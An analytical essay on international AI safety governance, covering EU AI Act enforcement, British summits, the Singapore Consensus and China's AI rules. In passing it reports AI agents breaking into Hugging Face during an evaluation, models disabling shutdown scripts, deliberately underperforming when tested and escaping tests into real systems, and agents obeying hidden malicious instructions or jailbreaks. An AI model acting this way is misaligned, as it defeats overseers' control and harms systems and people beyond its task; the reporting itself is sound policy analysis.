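The delays mostly affect protections for people inside Europe, while the rules closest to global catastrophic risk stayed on schedule. One likely reason is that the systemic risk rules have few opponents in Europe, which makes them easier to keep. The delayed high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses and public bodies, whereas the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected the systemic risk rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and most frontier companies are foreign.

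Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined €600 million.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 and cited Britain's institute as an example of how to recruit them. National authorities were also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their single point of contact, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,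 published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The first test came in July 2026, before the AI Office had its full powers, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. It was unclear whether the AI Office could have punished OpenAI even with its full powers, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is only a voluntary way of complying with the Act. The EU therefore has the least power over a model when the company is using it internally, which may be when people are most likely to lose control of it.

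The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter to EU leaders, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their own models.

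### Do safety rules make people trust and use AI?

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued in autumn 2026 that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption. Both claims are plausible, but neither is evidence that a law like the AI Act raises sales.

Surveys partly support the claim. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. About three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurances such as monitoring, independent checks or compliance with standards. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, 70 percent said AI needed regulation.

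But in the same survey, 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies, which generally have stronger regulators. This shows that people can trust AI a great deal without much regulation. It doesn't show that regulation lowers trust, because the two groups of countries differ in many other ways. People's survey answers may also differ from what they do when a chatbot is free and saves them an hour.

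The adoption figures raise similar doubts. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, although most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025, before any of the high-risk rules applied. In 2025 the share was 42 percent in Denmark and about 5 percent in Romania. The AI Act applies in both countries, so something else must explain the difference, such as skills, money or the kinds of business in each.

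Nobody can yet measure the effect of the rules most likely to build trust, because they won't apply until December 2027. A fair test would compare the same kind of product, such as recruitment software, before and after that date, inside and outside the EU.

Costs are also uncertain. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical AI system worth €170,000, and that checks could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. In the hospital example, a reliable test would be well worth that cost. But the EU has since conceded that the burden was heavier than it expected, so the 2021 figures are probably too low.

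Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows how regulation can shrink a market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have handled personal data badly, and losing those could have raised trust in the rest. Still, a safety law can also reduce people's choice of products, and small companies may find it hardest to comply.

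### What customers will pay for

If customers want safe AI, companies might supply it without a law. Tsoy models how far this works, using travel agencies that rent a language model to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore has reason to train the chatbot further and to pay its supplier more for a safer model.

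The amount of safety work depends on what an accident costs the agency. If doubling safety training halves the number of accidents, and agencies do some of the training themselves, then in Tsoy's model a new fine that doubles the cost of each accident to them raises total safety training by about 41 percent and cuts accidents by about 29 percent. A legal minimum has no effect if agencies already do more than it requires. A higher minimum raises safety but cuts profits, and a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies avoid this problem, but taxpayers must fund them.

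Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, but it helps explain why customers are unlikely to pay to reduce them. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot misleads a customer, but loses almost nothing if a stranger uses the same underlying AI model to plan a cyberattack on a power station. The agency might even prefer an AI model with fewer safeguards if it were cheaper or refused fewer harmless questions. Buyers therefore reward reliability, and the Act's systemic risk rules have to cover most of the other risks.

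If companies had to pay for the harm they cause to strangers, they would take some of that harm into account. Members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act partly for this reason. But no company could pay for a global pandemic, so the threat of lawsuits can't fully replace rules that apply before harm happens.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules often change products outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In the *de facto* version, a company follows EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. In the *de jure* version, other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already follow the EU rules want their local competitors to do the same.

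Bradford argues that the effect needs five conditions. The market must be large, its regulator must have the skill and power to enforce the rules, and its government must want stricter rules than other governments have. The targets of the rules must be unable to escape them by moving, which is why consumer protection rules spread abroad more easily than taxes on capital. Finally, companies must find it hard or expensive to make a separate product for each market.

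The EU easily meets the first condition, but it meets the second and third less well than it did in 2024, given the small evaluation team and the delays. The Act is designed to meet the fourth, because it applies to foreign companies that put models on the EU market and to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A company can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU. In 2024 Meta declined to offer European customers a model that could process images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

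Whether the fifth condition is met depends on the type of safeguard. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company normally does it once for the whole world. If it removes dangerous biology from the training data, or trains the model to accept correction, customers in Brazil and Kenya get the safer model too. But a filter that checks answers runs separately from the model, so a company can switch it on for Europe alone. The Code accepts both kinds, so it would have more jointness if companies relied on safeguards built into the model, though filters are often quicker and cheaper to add.

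There is some evidence that companies follow the rules beyond Europe. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that matters most for preventing catastrophe. The models these companies assess for the EU are usually the same ones they sell in the United States.

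It is harder to show that the EU changed what AI companies do. Several leading developers had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code's limits and safeguards resemble theirs. To some extent, the EU wrote down a standard that Californian companies had already set. That can still help, because a company under pressure from a rival can quietly relax its own safety commitments, but one that has signed the Code would also have to justify the change to a regulator.

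Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews (2025)). Yet Meta signed the voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, which suggests that it objected less to making safety promises than to making them to a regulator that could fine it. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was among the Code's first signatories either. The Act applies to Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but the AI Office can't recall copies of open-weight models they have already released.

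Other governments have copied parts of the Act. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 with extra duties for "high-impact" uses, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as the Code does. California's legislators may have followed the EU, or both may have drawn on what the companies were already doing. Japan passed a law without fines in May 2025, and Canada's bill on high-impact AI died in Parliament that January.

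The American government has opposed the EU's approach more directly. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU began to propose delays three months later, but its stated reasons were the late standards and the burden on business, and European companies had lobbied for a delay too. American pressure may have encouraged the retreat without causing it, and it did not stop the rules on frontier models from taking effect on time.

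The EU has since turned to diplomacy as well. It backs a proposal from Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, and it renewed its push for a global agreement after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. One reason is that a law for Europe's own market can't cover a model that a company never sells there. Another is that Europe could lose economically and politically if it regulated AI more strictly and other countries did not follow. Because of that risk, Ursula von der Leyen and her fellow commissioners had not decided in September 2026 whether to adopt stricter rules.

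## British summits and the Singapore Consensus: safety leadership as influence

Foreign companies follow EU rules because they want to sell in Europe. Britain and Singapore have much smaller markets, so they have sought influence by hosting meetings and supplying expertise that other governments lack.

Diplomatic influence means getting other governments or companies to do what they would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe this directly, but outsiders can check four signs of it:

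- whether other governments take up the subjects a state raises
- whether its staff and methods end up in international bodies
- whether companies give it access that they refuse to others
- whether other governments sign the texts it promotes.

Signatures are the easiest evidence of a state's influence to count, but they are also the weakest, because a government can sign a declaration without committing to anything new. A company's decision to grant a state access to its models is better evidence, since the company gives something up. Even then, the state may only have taken the lead on something others were already doing.

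### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Meeting | Main results | Who signed | Did Britain sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier AI and a mandate for a scientific report | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Yes, as host |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration, plans for a network of safety institutes, and company safety commitments | Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration; 16 companies made the commitments | Yes, as co-host |
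| Paris, February 2025 | A declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI | Dozens of countries, including France, China and India | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with voluntary projects | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Yes |

Britain's main achievement at Bletchley was to get the United States and China to sign the same statement on catastrophic AI risk. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or a failure of control. But they also agreed that each country's approach could differ with its "national circumstances", so no country had to pass a law. Quartz reported that the summit did not aim to set binding rules, though OpenAI, Google DeepMind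 and Anthropic agreed to "deepen access" to their models.

The companies made more specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. China's government took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

At the Paris summit, the French hosts gave less attention to catastrophe, and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of it but found too little "practical clarity" about global governance, and too little about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The prime minister's spokesman said Britain would only join initiatives in its "national interests",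 according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

The United States also refused to sign, so many people suspected Britain of trying to please the new Trump administration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls that explanation convenient and looks for domestic causes, such as the government's view of AI as a source of growth. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing.

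Whether a country signed the Paris AI summit declaration is a poor guide to how much it cared about safety. China signed and Britain declined (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*), even though Britain was running one of the world's largest government programmes for testing frontier models at the time.

Britain had also lost control of the agenda. It called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but later hosts dropped "safety" from the name, calling theirs the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote before the New Delhi meeting that safety in poorer countries was closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data. These priorities were reasonable but differed from those Britain had chosen in 2023.

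### The Manchester Compact

Britain will get another chance to set the agenda in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In September 2026 Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in his first speech to the United Nations. That partnership may make it harder for China to see Britain as neutral.

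On 30 November Burnham went further before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

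Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

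Most of this resembles what the scientists in Venice had asked for two years earlier. Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December.

The compact is still a proposal, and the American government may resist it. A White House official said in September that Washington would ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The G20 can't force any member to act, but governments often cite its agreed wording when they make their own rules. Britain may be able to avoid a direct clash with Washington, because none of the four principles requires a new institution. Enikos (2026),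 a Greek news site summarising an analysis by Politico, reports that Britain will start by seeking agreement on technical standards.

Burnham's position is weakest on Britain's own law. He wants independent experts to be able to check developers everywhere, but his own institute can't examine a model without the company's permission. Twycross wrote in July 2025 that ministers were "clear in our ambition" to legislate on AI, but sixteen months later the government was putting international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

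One argument for this order is that companies could not avoid a rule that every large economy had adopted. But Britain is asking others to accept a duty it hasn't imposed on companies at home, and it may wait years for agreement. At the hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham answers that people in the leading laboratories were themselves calling for intervention, which may be true but doesn't give anyone the right to see the redacted material.

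### Singapore brings rivals together

Singapore has mostly hosted scientists and left leaders' summits to larger countries. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for safety research, and Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. Each meeting led to a "Singapore Consensus", a research agenda that does not bind governments.

The contributors are an unusual mix. In 2026 they included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, alongside staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. They also included officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, and researchers from a Chinese state institute for communications technology. Neither year's list names anyone from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, so Singapore has had more success with American companies and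 academics than with their government.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for cooperation on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. A crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether, and knowing how to prevent one gives neither company much of an advantage.

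They suggest four areas where this may apply to AI:

- ways to verify claims about a system
- standards for managing risk
- methods of evaluating risk
- thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

A threshold is probably the easiest of these to share. If American and Chinese scientists agree that a model is too dangerous to release when it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, neither side learns how to build a better model. Evaluation methods are harder to share, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information.

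Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to open-weight models, whose misuse can harm any country. They recommend shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reports of serious cyber incidents involving AI. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

The aviation comparison is limited because Boeing and Airbus answer to regulators who can ground their planes, and they don't design airliners to defeat each other. American and Chinese AI developers also supply technology that their countries' armed forces may use against each other. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Developers who don't use those methods need stronger incentives more than an agreed list of research topics.

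Singapore's officials hear early what both American and Chinese developers are worried about, because they help produce the Singapore Consensus. Ten people from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates communications and media, contributed to the 2026 edition. One sat on the steering committee, and others coordinated the writing or ran the secretariat. The work also raises Singapore's standing. A companion report on AI agents compares its governance with that of the United States, China and the EU, though it has only about six million people. Singapore also has an interest in compatible rules, because it depends on trade with both the United States and China and would suffer if it had to choose between their rules.

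Singapore's position as a host is valuable because few countries have the trust of both Washington and Beijing. But Singapore has to protect that trust, which leaves it little room to press either power on a disputed point. The Consensus covers technical research and leaves out policy, where disagreement would be sharper. Singapore would also lose some of its advantage if the two powers began to discuss AI safety directly, even though that might make the world safer.

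### A scientific report and a network of institutes

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at Bletchley, has continued even though the politics have changed since that meeting. Full editions were published in January 2025 and February 2026. The list of countries that nominated advisers for the second edition includes China but not the United States.

Britain has real but deliberately limited influence over the report. Nine of the AI Security Institute's staff work in the report's secretariat, alongside staff of Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The writers, led by the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full control of the content, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues make no policy recommendations. Other governments would have less reason to believe the findings if British officials could edit them.

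A country with no AI experts can read the report for free, so the work has high jointness. Britain's private benefit is mostly reputation. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier partly to avoid duplicating such work.

The Seoul summit led to the network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same model in different languages and compared results. Small differences in method can change a score, so countries need such exercises before they can rely on one another's tests.

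China isn't a member. The network survived the change of government in Washington, but in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, which gives its institute regular influence over what the members measure and how.

### How the first draft shapes a standard

Technical standards bodies turn such methods into documents that companies and regulators use. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national bodies such as Britain's BSI. A member can propose a new standard and attach a draft. If enough members approve the project and offer experts, the proposer normally supplies the project leader. The experts then revise the draft until the members are ready to vote on it.

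Whoever drafts first has an advantage at each step. The draft fixes the terms and the structure, and a country that dislikes them has to write an alternative and find support for it. Companies that already work the way the draft describes have little to change. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that getting involved early is a major source of power in these bodies.

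Britain has turned a national standard into an international one before. BSI published BS 7799, a standard for information security, in 1995. ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, adopted the first part in 2000, and the second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Companies around the world now use it, and British firms that had followed the original had a head start.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the gain one country can get only at the other's expense. Suppose Britain and South Korea test AI models by different methods. A common method would be worth 10 to each country, less 4 for the one that has to switch. If they adopt the British method, Britain gains 10 and South Korea gains 6. If they adopt the Korean one, the gains are reversed. South Korea would rather accept a British proposal than have no common method, so being first is worth 4 to Britain. But the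 two countries together gain 16 in either case, and if they fight too long over the 4, both could lose the rest.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. This helps explain why Burnham wanted his institute's proposals ready before the Miami summit. The G20 is not a standards body, so its approval would only be a start. Britain had also hoped to write AI standards with the United States under a technology agreement. But Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes the deal's revival as partial, with disputes over digital taxes and online safety unresolved.

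A good standard could reduce global risk, for instance by describing how to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. But a standard that merely recorded what its drafters' companies already did could do harm, because other governments might then treat weak tests as sufficient. International standards also commonly take about three years to complete, and by then developers have replaced the models the drafters had in mind.

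### Did other states change what they did?

The spread of safety institutes is the best evidence that British leadership mattered. Britain announced the first in autumn 2023. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November. These governments hired staff and began testing models, which is a bigger commitment than signing a declaration. They might eventually have set up institutes without Britain, but they copied its idea of a technical body inside government and had a network to join.

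The American institute is weaker evidence. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it within days of Britain's, so her officials had probably been planning it already, though the British summit may have given them a deadline.

Companies also changed their conduct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, after the Seoul commitments. But Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI published one a month after that summit. The Seoul commitments probably had more effect on companies that had not yet written a framework.

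The most important decisions are evidence for the view that the summits produced mainly prestige and declarations. No government appears to have delayed or restricted a model because of something it signed at a summit. China signed at Bletchley and again in Paris without giving foreign inspectors access to its developers. The United States signed at Bletchley but was campaigning against new international institutions three years later. Britain lost access to Anthropic's strongest model in June 2026, when the US government wanted that access ended.

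The record suggests that British and Singaporean leadership changed how governments study AI risk and who talks to whom, but there is little sign that it changed how fast the leading powers build AI. The changes in research and contact still have value in an emergency, because officials who have already tested models together will find it easier to exchange warnings.

### When every state wants to lead

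Several governments and groups now want the same role. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The EU is seeking a global agreement, and China is building its own institutions. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented.

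Leadership is partly rivalrous because it requires followers. If five governments each write a testing standard and none accepts another's, all five can claim to lead, but developers face five sets of tests and no government gains influence.

In the economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests, rivals can together spend most of a prize's value trying to win it. Each contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With *n* identical contenders and a prize worth V, each spends (n − 1)V/n². If leadership is worth £100 million, two contenders spend £25 million each, half the prize in total. Five spend £16 million each, or £80 million in total, and each has an expected gain of only £4 million.

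In Tullock's model, spending only improves a contender's chance of winning. In AI safety, it can also benefit other countries, depending on what it buys. A ceremony does little for them, but a free testing tool remains useful abroad even if the country that made it loses the contest. Competition for influence can therefore add to global protection when governments compete by publishing better research, tests and evidence.

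Wanting credit can still get in the way of an agreement. China might accept a testing standard more readily if Singapore proposed it than if Britain did, because of Britain's close defence ties with the United States. Britain would then have to choose between getting more countries to use the standard and getting credit for it.

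## China: control at home, military reliability and standing abroad

China has no competitive elections and sees the United States as its main rival, but its government wants much of what other governments want from AI safety. It wants weapons that its commanders can control, protection for its citizens against fraud, and a say in international rules. It also wants chatbots whose output doesn't challenge the Communist Party.

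### What a chatbot must pass before release

China has no single law on AI, though Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government will speed up work on one. For now, companies follow a set of rules that Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards.

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They ban content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or the overthrow of the socialist system, and they require companies to guard against discrimination and protect personal data. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies had registered more than 300 services by the end of 2024. The rules cover only services offered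 to the public in mainland China, so a company can build a model and use it internally without registering.

To register, a company tests its model against requirements from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 published these requirements in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that must be reliable, such as medical advice.

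The company must prepare at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

These rules protect both citizens and the party. Even the group of risks about socialist values includes pornography and violence as well as subversion. Some rules clearly serve citizens, such as the 2026 ban on virtual partners for minors described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. Others serve the party at citizens' expense. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 protects the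 party's authority without protecting anyone from harm.

In the joint products model, censorship counts as a national private benefit because no other country's rules can supply it. But the benefit goes to China's rulers, and many citizens would be better off without censorship. The private benefit also comes with no global one, since censorship makes nobody abroad safer.

The methods and institutions China uses for censorship could do more to reduce global risk than censorship itself does. Techniques that train a model to refuse political questions can also train it to refuse questions about growing a pathogen, and Chinese officials can already keep a chatbot off the market, which Britain's AI Security Institute can't do. Adding questions about pathogens to the required tests would take little work. But these tests examine what a model tells the public, so officials would learn little from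 them about what an AI agent might do inside the company that built it.

### Where catastrophe appears in the rules

In 2024 TC260 urged developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it didn't require them to test for any of this. The first national standards on AI security came in 2025 and dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

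Frontier risks get much more attention in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide that TC260 writes under the CAC's direction and has revised every September since 2024. The first version already included the risk that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

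The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), includes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test into real systems. The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself and asks whether it will advance faster than people can foresee and control. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks and says AI should stay under human control at all times.

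The same drafters call innovation the first priority. Their list of safety risks includes rogue AI agents and models that produce illegal information, such as banned opinions. It also includes foreign export controls, such as those of the United States, that could cut off China's supply of chips.

| Document | Binding? | Protection of citizens | Protection of party control | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
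| Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | Discrimination, personal data | Ban on subversive content | None |
| Rules on labelling AI content, 2025 | Yes | Visible labels on synthetic images and text | Hidden data showing which service made the content | None |
| National standard for generative AI, 2025 | In practice, for registration | Most of the 31 risks | Part of the group on socialist values | No required tests |
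| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | No | Privacy, bias, injuries from robots | Illegal content | Loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks |

China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China notes that it created no new legal requirements.

Some official experts have given loss of control a fairly low priority. According to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in a 2025 report but ranked it medium to low because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Another sign is the safety benchmark from CAICT, a state research institute. The benchmark has covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but a May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, meaning made-up answers, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

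Attention to these risks grew in 2026. China set up a standards group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, in March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to AI Safety in China. One of Zhou's deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so people who study runaway AI now work in the same group as people who enforce political control.

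Biological misuse has taken longer to get attention. A government white paper on arms control in late 2025 discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other AI-assisted weapons. By September 2026 the CAC had raised both biological risks and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### Commanders who don't trust the machine

The registration rules don't apply to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but Chinese military writers have discussed unreliable AI for years. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers doubted that commanders would trust systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow. They also worried that an enemy could deceive such systems or attack the networks they depend on, and that mistakes could escalate a crisis. Many thought the PLA, which has not fought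 a major war since 1979, lacked good data for training military AI.

Much the same worries led the Pentagon to ask for assurance. Journal articles are imperfect evidence of what an army does, because researchers may stress a problem to win money for solving it. But these researchers were writing for Chinese readers and had little reason to invent weaknesses for a foreign audience.

The PLA also has a reason to rely on machines, because it has doubts about its officers and might hope that software would decide better. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected the PLA's criticisms of itself in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). One of them, the "five incapables", is a slogan about officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

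Some Chinese officers have expected machines to take over decisions in combat. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) cites Chen Hanghui, of a PLA command college, who thought combat would eventually become too fast for human minds and that people would have to leave most decisions to machines. A 2025 commentary in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, argued instead that AI should support commanders and not replace them.

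Politics probably favours the second view. The PLA serves the Communist Party, whose leaders have insisted since Mao that the party must command the gun. A weapon that chose its own targets against orders would break that principle, just as a disloyal general would. The party therefore has an unusually strong reason to want military AI it can control, and foreigners would benefit too if that control prevented an accidental attack. But as in the American case, it would not protect anyone from harm that leaders order.

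China has been careful not to promise too much. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it described five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is powerful enough to kill.
- No human controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It can learn on its own and develop in ways people did not expect.

Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own would not fit the description if its operators could call it back, so a ban based on these features would restrict the PLA very little.

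In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as an example of rivals cooperating on a risk that neither can reduce alone. Each leader already had his own reason to keep that decision in human hands. The agreement lets each tell the other that he intends to do so, but it includes no way to verify it.

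### Cheap models and the value of trust

The spread of Chinese open-weight models suggests that other things can matter more in foreign markets than the advantage strict safety rules should give a country if buyers pay more for AI they can trust. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the models barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

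Companies had heard such warnings before. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

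Such findings haven't put buyers off, partly because open weights reduce the need to trust the seller. A company can run a downloaded model on its own servers, so its data need not go to China and the developer can't switch the model off. Anthropic's customers had no such protection when it had to withdraw Fable in June 2026. Running a model locally doesn't remove hidden flaws, but it deals with some of the risks that worry businesses most.

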